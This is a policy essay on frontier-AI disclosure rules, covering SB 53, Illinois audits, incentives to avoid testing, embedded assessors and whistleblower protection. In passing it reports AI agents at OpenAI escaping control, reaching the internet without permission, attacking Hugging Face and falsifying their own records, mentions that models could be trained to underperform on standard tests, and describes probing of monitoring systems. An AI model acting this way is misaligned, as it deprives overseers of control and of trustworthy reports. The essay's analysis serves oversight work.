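
A redaction leaves a visible gap, but a developer that writes a summary can leave out a test score without marking, describing or justifying the omission, so it rarely needs the redaction clause. A rule could prevent this by requiring the developer to write the full report first, file it with the authority, and produce the public version by marking deletions in the full report.

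### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned vague wording in a developer's own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

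OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

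The critics attacked both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

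OpenAI explained the narrower meaning in a document published with the model, when it already knew the test results, though it may have intended that meaning all along. If the explanation materially changed the framework, rather than clarifying what it had always meant, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Otherwise, the company had to do nothing more.

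Two drafting changes would make such disputes easier to settle. When a framework has two reasonable meanings, the law could apply the stricter one unless the developer had published a clarification before it began testing. Courts often treat unclear contracts similarly, interpreting them against the party that wrote them. The law could also require every condition in a framework to have a measurable test. Even if everyone had agreed on the meaning of "in conjunction with", nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether the model had "long-range autonomy" without knowing how long a range the company meant.

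### How developers' documents score

Vague conditions are common in these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

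Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes.

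Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so low scores against that standard are not surprising. It is fairer to compare companies with what other AI developers already do. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But the grades involve judgement, and they reflect whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether it keeps it. They also predate SB 53's start in January 2026, so they cannot show whether the law has improved the frameworks.

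Disclosure more broadly may have got worse. Developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between the two years, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. The wide range of scores in 2025 is more informative than the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions and stay in business.

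### Replacing paragraphs with fields

A regulator can leave less room for vague prose by asking for specific facts in separate fields. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose questions about models that developers use for their own research, such as whether a model usually works without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer could answer both in one line of the quarterly summary that SB 53 requires.

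The same approach works for test results. Suppose a developer writes, "The model performed well below our threshold for long-range autonomy, and internal experts confirmed this assessment." The table presents the same report as separate fields, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Solves at least 50% of software tasks that take a skilled engineer 40 hours or more |
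| **Date set** | 2 March, before the first scored run |
| **Test** | 60 tasks, one attempt each, with web access and a code editor |
| **Result** | 21 of 60 solved (35%) |
| **Uncertainty** | 95% confidence interval: 24% to 48% |
| **Expert judgement** | Five reviewers; four judged the model below the threshold, one above |
| **Known weakness of the test** | Stopped each attempt after ten hours; nine attempts were still making progress |
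| **Safeguards not applied as a result** | Continuous monitoring for deception |

The model is still below the threshold, but "well below" now looks doubtful. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a test of only 60 tasks, and two or three more successes would have raised its upper end above 50%. The interval does not account for the time limit, which probably lowered the score. If all nine unfinished attempts had succeeded, the model would have solved 30 tasks and exactly reached the threshold. An official who read the table would know to ask for a longer run.

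The fields also make it easier to prove that a report is false. "Well below" is hard to disprove, but if a firm entered 21 when the model had solved 31, the test logs would contradict the entry. Hope and colleagues similarly argue that specific statements in securities filings are easier to verify later.

A fixed template covers only the dangers its designers thought of. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and a fixed template would give them no reason to improve. Each report should therefore include a short open question, such as "What is the most worrying behaviour you observed that no other field covers?" If a company answered "none", the authority could check that claim against the company's internal records.

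Numbers can also make unlike things look comparable. Two developers might both report a score of 35%, even though one used much harder tasks. A standard set of tasks would help, but developers could then train their models to do badly on it, and the tasks would become outdated as models improved. Some judgements don't fit into a field. An expert may distrust a reassuring score because the model behaved oddly during the test, and the explanation may need a page. The developer should attach that reasoning to the form, within a strict length limit, and the authority should revise the fields every year.

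Detailed fields also create security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that they could reveal research strategy to competitors and help people, or misaligned models, evade safeguards. They recommend giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. These risks justify publishing a range instead of an exact figure for some fields, such as the share of computing power a developer uses internally, but they don't justify omitting the field from the public version. A reader who sees "withheld for security" beside a named measure at least knows that the developer has an answer.

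## Rules that make it safer not to know

A law that makes developers disclose whatever they find can give them a reason to look less. A developer that never runs a test has no bad score to hide, and one that does not monitor its agents has no incidents to report. Economists have studied this effect since at least the 1980s, and some of their models are a direct argument against a compulsory register of tests.

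### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose a firm's product has an 80% chance of being good and worth 100 to buyers, and a 20% chance of being bad and worth nothing. Nobody knows which it is, so buyers will pay 80 for it. The firm can find out for certain with a test that costs 5.

If the law requires the firm to disclose every result, a firm that tests will sell for 100 four times in five and for nothing otherwise. It receives 80 on average, or 75 after paying for the test. It would receive 80 without testing, so it chooses not to test.

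Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and buyers cannot see whether the firm has tested. If they believe it has not, they will pay 80 when it discloses nothing. The firm can exploit this by testing in secret, showing a good result and hiding a bad one. It then sells for 100 after a good result and 80 after a bad one, which averages 96, or 91 after the cost of testing. But once buyers suspect that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, they offer it nothing, so the firm has to test to make any sale.

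| Rule and buyers' belief | Firm earns without testing | Firm earns by testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Must disclose every result** | 80 | 75 |
| **May stay silent; buyers think it has not tested** | 80 | 91 |
| **May stay silent; buyers think it has tested** | 0 | 75 |

Buyers end up fully informed under the voluntary rule but uninformed under the mandatory one. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes this paradox, in which a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. The firm in the example would welcome a mandate, because it could then stay ignorant without arousing suspicion. The result depends on the test being cheap. Testing in secret raises the average price by 16, so if the test costs more than that, a firm that buyers believe to be untested has no reason to test.

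Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed a more realistic case, in which risks vary widely and some firms can investigate more cheaply than others. Some firms still investigate under a mandate, because knowing the risk helps them set a better price. But fewer do than under voluntary disclosure, because firms can no longer hide bad news and buyers no longer suspect uninformed firms of hiding it. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In one simple version of the model, a firm under a mandate gains only half as much from the information as society does, so it skips some tests that are worth running.

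Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information, and that sellers should have to disclose. In the example, the test changes the price but doesn't improve the product, so the 5 is wasted. A test for biological danger is worth more, because a developer that gets a bad result can add safeguards before anyone is hurt.

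Similar arguments apply to research. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* models a biased researcher whose audience cannot see how much work they have done. To prove their honesty, this researcher must do extra research and disclose all of it. The extra research can benefit society, so a mandate that makes it unnecessary can do harm. Herresthal (2020) found conditions under which a decision maker does better when testing is hidden.

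Dahm, González and Porteiro (2008), in *Trials, tricks and transparency*, found that a compulsory register of drug companies' trials, combined with a voluntary database of results, can reveal every trial and every result. But companies then gain less from trials and have less reason to run them. Dahm et al. preferred the voluntary database alone in principle, but gave qualified support to a compulsory register where doctors cannot correctly anticipate which trials companies will run.

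That exception probably applies to AI. The voluntary rule works only if readers treat silence as a bad sign, and many participants in the experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin did not. If buyers in the example never become suspicious, the firm keeps testing and hides every bad result. Even in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where consumers reason perfectly, the extra information that firms reveal under voluntary disclosure is all favourable. A safety agency mainly needs the unfavourable results, so it would gain little from the extra testing unless developers acted on those results themselves.

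### Reasons to test anyway

The firm in the example can only disclose or hide a bad result, but an AI developer can often fix the problem. Suppose that a repair costs 30 and makes a bad product good. Under the mandate, a firm that tests then earns 100 if the product is good and 70 if it needs repair. That averages 94, or 89 after the cost of the test, which is more than the 80 it would earn without testing. Testing is worthwhile as long as the repair costs less than 75.

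Developers also test to compare models and attract customers. Charnock and colleagues write that developers already routinely publish scores on software engineering and AI research tests when they release a model. They also argue that finding worrying internal uses is in a developer's own interest, because the developer can then address them before they lead to a serious incident or a penalty.

These motives are weaker for some dangers than for others. Customers will pay for a model that finds software flaws, so developers will measure that skill whatever the law requires. Few customers will pay more because a developer has checked whether its model can help a novice make a toxin, or whether it sabotages research inside the company. Fixing such problems can also delay a release or make the model less useful, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. A disclosure duty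 is most likely to discourage tests for these dangers.

Besides testing thoroughly or not at all, developers can usually run a weak test, which costs less and is less likely to find anything. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows how the standard of proof affects this choice. In one example, a sender wants to persuade a receiver that a claim is true, and both initially give it a 25% chance. If the sender can prove only that the chance is at least 50%, it chooses an investigation whose best outcome is exactly 50%. If it can also prove a chance of at least 90%, it investigates more thoroughly. If only certainty counts as proof, it investigates fully and learns whether the claim is true.

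*Test Design* reaches the compatible conclusion that sellers who choose their own tests tend to prefer simple pass/fail certification, and that a planner can improve the information in the market by raising the standard. An authority that accepts weak tests as evidence of safety should therefore expect to receive weak tests. But investigation is free in Escudé's model. If a demanding test is expensive and optional, a developer may not test at all.

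### Evidence that people avoid bad news

The clearest evidence comes from air pollution. US state and local governments run the monitors that check their own compliance with federal limits, and a breach can force them to pay for expensive emissions cuts. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The Environmental Protection Agency blamed an equipment malfunction.

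Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, investigated whether such gaps were accidental. Local governments issue public alerts when they forecast dirty air, so an alert is a sign that officials expect high readings. The Jersey City monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but this fell by 28 percentage points on alert days. Mu and colleagues tested 1,359 monitors by comparing each one's record on alert days with its record on randomly chosen days. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already breaking federal standards.

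The federal rules made this easy because they typically let a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and regulators ignored the missing days. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might have been doing maintenance before pollution arrived. Mu and colleagues replied that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to measure.

The study compares days under one set of rules, not places with and without a duty to disclose, so it cannot show how much such a duty reduces monitoring overall. It also concerns governments rather than companies. But it suggests that people who can predict bad readings will use whatever gaps in monitoring a rule allows. A developer that had to monitor only 75% of its agents' runs could leave out the riskiest quarter.

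Some people respond by measuring more. Mu and colleagues cite earlier research in which local agencies took extra drinking water samples to avoid appearing to break the standards. If an AI rule judged developers by the share of tests their models failed, developers could similarly add easy tests to lower that share.

Meta has been accused of limiting what its researchers could ask. The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) describes testimony to Congress that the company used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on its virtual-reality products. A letter to Meta from members of the U.S. Senate (2025) says that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. It also says that Meta's lawyers reportedly wanted to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. American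 privacy law imposes duties on a general-audience service that knows it is collecting data from a child under 13.

Meta replied that the examples were cherry-picked, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Even if the allegations are true, fear of leaks and lawsuits may have influenced the company more than any duty to report.

The drug industry offers little evidence on whether reporting rules lead firms to test less. A 2007 law made drug companies post trial results, but they could not avoid it by abandoning trials, because the Food and Drug Administration will not approve a new drug without them. American AI developers need no such approval, so they are freer to respond to a reporting rule by testing less.

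### Deadlines that start with discovery

The state deadlines for reporting incidents all depend on what the developer knows. New York's clock can start at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so developers there cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, as they might in California. But in both states, the clock never starts if the developer doesn't learn the facts.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than one that notices an attack at once. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. None of this proves that OpenAI chose not to look.

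If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, when it says it identified the link, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August and a 72-hour one on 23 July. If the 72 hours had run from the start of the attack on 11 July, the report would have been due on 14 July. Shortening the deadline would have made the report due twelve days earlier, and changing the starting point would have made it due another nine days earlier.

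A law can start the reporting period when the developer *should* have known of an incident. Federal health-privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. They also count the knowledge of any employee, other than the person who committed the breach, as the organisation's own. One team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, so such a clause would have prevented the company from arguing that the relevant staff did not know.

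The disadvantage is that one alert among thousands can look like an obvious warning after a disaster, so a developer cannot be sure at the time whether an alert has started its deadline. It may file many precautionary reports or spend heavily on lawyers. Starting the clock at a recorded event, such as a specified type of security alert or a complaint from the owner of an affected system, would reduce this uncertainty. But a developer could then set its alerts to go off less often, unless the law also required it to monitor.

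### Requiring developers to look

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would not discourage firms from gathering information if the government could perfectly regulate how they gather it. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test the durability of brake cables. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

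The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and track serious incidents, so a European provider cannot lawfully avoid bad news by not looking for it. The American state laws require a developer to follow its own framework but don't specify any tests. A state could require a short list of tests for the most dangerous capabilities, set a minimum effort for each, and let developers add their own. The agency would need experts to keep the list current, and some developers would do only the minimum.

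A monitoring duty should cover every run in which a developer has weakened a model's safeguards, since these are the runs it might most want to leave out. For other runs, the authority could allow gaps but assume that the missing results were unfavorable. Mu and colleagues suggest something similar for pollution, replacing missing readings with estimates from nearby monitors. Their estimates explained 81% of the variation in fine-particle readings, though they could fill only 39% of the gaps.

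If a developer monitored 7,500 of 10,000 agent runs and found six incidents, the authority could assume that the other 2,500 had incidents at twice that rate. This would add four incidents, for a total of ten. A developer that thought the estimate unfair could monitor more runs. This would require more computing power and staff, and customers would lose some privacy because records of agents' work can contain their data.

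Predictable checks can also shift the problem to times when no one is checking. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study places that monitored the air only once every six days, and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. An authority that checks a sample of a developer's runs should therefore choose them at random, without advance notice.

### Making bad news cheaper to report

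A developer is more willing to report a problem if it expects to pay less for reporting it than for hiding it. Under SB 53, an incident is not itself a violation, but reporting one might reveal that the developer violated the law by breaking its own framework. If a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of being caught, reporting is cheaper only if it reduces the penalty by more than 90%. If the chance is 50%, a discount of just over half is enough. A government that is better at catching firms that hide problems can therefore offer a smaller discount.

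The EPA has long offered such discounts. It generally waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own systematic audits, report it within 21 days and correct it. It can still recover any money they saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that companies find through monitoring the law already requires. An AI rule should leave out this exclusion, because it would remove the reward for reporting what compulsory monitoring finds.

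Leniency weakens deterrence, because a developer can take a risk knowing that confessing will reduce its penalty. An authority can limit this effect by reducing penalties only for prompt reports made before anyone else has raised the problem, and by refusing reductions to developers that repeat the violation.

**Lawsuits.** State penalties are small compared with what a court might order. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that records of internal warnings and testing will influence judges and juries in cases against AI companies. Meta expects to overturn $25 billion of the $42 billion on appeal, but a company's lawyers may still advise it to keep fewer records. They could point to California's recent lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents. A developer that kept no count could not have supplied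 that evidence.

Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using incident reports as evidence. The exemption from public records laws does not do this, because a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy. A 2005 federal law generally keeps reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations out of lawsuits, while leaving patients' medical records available. An AI law could similarly protect the report but not the underlying logs, test results and messages. Injured people would lose a convenient summary of what went wrong, and companies would try to label ordinary documents as part of a report.

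Broader immunity would be a mistake, because liability gives developers a reason to look for risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, has a reason to learn about risks whether or not it must disclose them. California's complaint treats OpenAI's alleged failure to monitor its agents as part of the wrongdoing, so ignorance may be a poor defence. Leniency and protection for reports should therefore be available only to developers that have carried out the required tests and monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could neglect its monitoring, learn of an attack from the victim, and still claim leniency for reporting it promptly.

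## Checking the reports and deciding who may read them

A developer that runs every required test can still misreport the results. Whether anyone notices depends on who checks the report and who may read it. Illinois is the only American state that will require an outside audit of frontier developers, and it lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Economists have tested that arrangement on polluting factories in India.

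### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Traditionally, each factory hired and paid the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

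- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust). When the researchers' engineers measured the same factories, 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

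The factories also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. The fall was modest, but the regulator achieved it without tightening limits or raising fines.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. An audit of an AI developer is also harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, because it involves judgement about documents and internal practices. A second team could still rerun a test or count the incidents in a log if the developer had kept the model and the records.

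### What Illinois requires

From 2028, the auditor in Illinois must judge whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency requirements, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe. The law entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets but leave less evidence for anyone checking the audit later.

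The Illinois General Assembly's act includes some protections against compliant auditors. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. These protections don't address the main problem in Gujarat, which was that auditors needed factories to hire them again. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year in profit from a developer, and a critical report cuts its chance of keeping the work from 90% to 30%. That report costs the auditor $120,000 in expected profit the next year, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the results.

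Illinois could remove this pressure by choosing the auditors itself. The state will already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors from that money. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few large developers and few qualified auditors, some of whom will have worked for a competitor. The state could instead exclude auditors with conflicts and draw from the rest, or appoint each auditor for a fixed term that the developer cannot shorten.

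Back-checks would also be useful in small numbers. If an auditor approved five false statements and a second team rechecked a random fifth of all the statements in the audit, the second team would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. An auditor who expected this would have good reason to check carefully the first time.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives the redacted copy, and if officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The developer could therefore black out evidence that officials need to enforce the law. Trade secrets are a reason to keep such passages from competitors, but a weak reason to keep them from an agency that does not have to disclose the unredacted report.

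### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting outside assessors before any American law required it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an *embedded assessment* as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested models from outside, so they could not see how a developer monitored its own agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

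Anthropic went further in October and gave six METR employees continuing access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

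In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developer's control. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

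In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but welcomed it because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

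| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who can cut or delay the published report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois audit, from 2028** | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Everything reasonably necessary to check compliance | The developer can redact, but must publish within 30 days |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Employee-like access | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
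| **OpenAI's pilots** | OpenAI | METR's donors, for METR | What the agreed scope covers | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |

METR relies on donations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but American law gives bank examiners the right to enter, and a bank cannot end the arrangement over a report it dislikes. American nuclear plants must also give the government's resident inspectors office space and immediate access to the site. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and an assessor that fears losing its access is in a similar position to an auditor that fears losing a client.

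### What the public learns from an insider

METR published its first major report under these arrangements on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

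METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a developer speeds up its research would help rivals do the same. But Anthropic decided what to redact from a report about itself, and readers cannot tell whether it removed more than that reason justified.

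Readers do at least know that something is missing, because METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on what it removed. The report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Such a statement also lets readers compare reports over time. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research considers a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential.

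METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

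The public statement was not false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Only readers of the private version could have noticed how close the estimate was.

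### How a scope limits an investigation

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what an assessor can miss even when a company cooperates. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team also had so many records to analyse that it had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

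Each restriction limits what readers can conclude. METR inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote at the time. If it could have rerun the model, it might have changed one condition, such as how OpenAI scored the test, and seen whether the agents still attacked. With direct access to the infrastructure data, it could have checked the agents' records against an independent account of what happened on the servers. This would have been especially useful because some agents had falsified their records, perhaps in ways METR did not detect.

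The agreed subject was narrow too. METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. That does not explain why OpenAI failed to act on warning signs in May and June, which matters as much for preventing another attack. To understand that failure, the public has relied largely on the company's own timeline, journalists and California's lawsuit.

A narrow scope can be reasonable. Six days was too short to investigate the whole company, and a team that tried might have learned little. But readers may treat "an independent investigation found no sign of X" as reassurance when nobody looked for X. An assessor's report should therefore list what the assessor asked to see, what the company refused and why. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors receive any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with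 them. They also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. If a serious concern remains unresolved, the assessor should be able to take it to the board and eventually to a government body.

### Employees who report problems

Even an assessor with wide access often depends on an employee to point to the right file. SB 53 protects some employees who report problems. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

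The protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes an engineer on another team who notices falsified test results. It also excludes contractors, who the San Francisco Public Press reports often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Earlier drafts protected both groups, as well as board members. Federal laws for aviation, railways and carmakers protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

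SB 53 protects employees before any harm occurs if they reasonably believe that a catastrophe could happen, and they don't have to prove that the belief is correct. The Public Press also concluded that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, which is too strong. But the feared harm must meet the statute's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee who told the attorney general in June 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission would have had to argue that this showed a danger on that scale, or that OpenAI was violating SB 53.

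California's general whistleblower law gives employees outside the definition some protection if they report a suspected legal violation, but much less if they report a danger that breaks no law. The second situation is the usual one when a reporting rule has a narrow trigger.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended protecting a narrower group of people, telling the Public Press that if too many qualify, more of them may use the protection unfairly, and that developers legitimately want to protect their trade secrets. But SB 53 protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company, not reports to journalists or competitors. Reporting to a law enforcement agency puts few trade secrets at risk, so limiting who may receive reports already addresses much of the concern about protecting more people.

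On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

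Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety and shared them with a trusted evaluator. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees will say less if they believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired.

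The case also shows a gap in the law. As safety researchers, the three were probably covered employees, but METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list but not the auditor it requires developers to hire. An employee who tells that auditor about a false entry in a test record therefore has no protection under the Illinois act's whistleblower section. A legislature could add auditors and appointed assessors to the list. They already have duties of confidentiality, so this would not make secrets public.

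Employees also need to be able to win a dispute. California's rule is strong for those who qualify. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

### When publication helps and when it backfires

Auditors, assessors and employees can detect a false report, but a regulator that learns of it privately may do nothing. Publication lets other readers respond. In other industries, it has sometimes made firms safer, but it has also made them behave worse.

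The best evidence for making reports public comes from American mines. Since 2010, mining companies that file with the SEC have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government's mine-safety agency already published the same records on its website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), they found that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. Companies could have lowered the injury figure by leaving injuries unreported, but government inspectors issue the citations, so underreporting is less likely to explain that fall.

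Productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies put real effort into safety. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings responded to safety problems in the financial reports, so greater awareness among investors probably explains at least part of the effect. Public facts can therefore have little influence until they reach readers who matter to the firm. Under the state AI laws, incident figures will appear only in anonymised annual reports, so investors won't be able to link them to a company.

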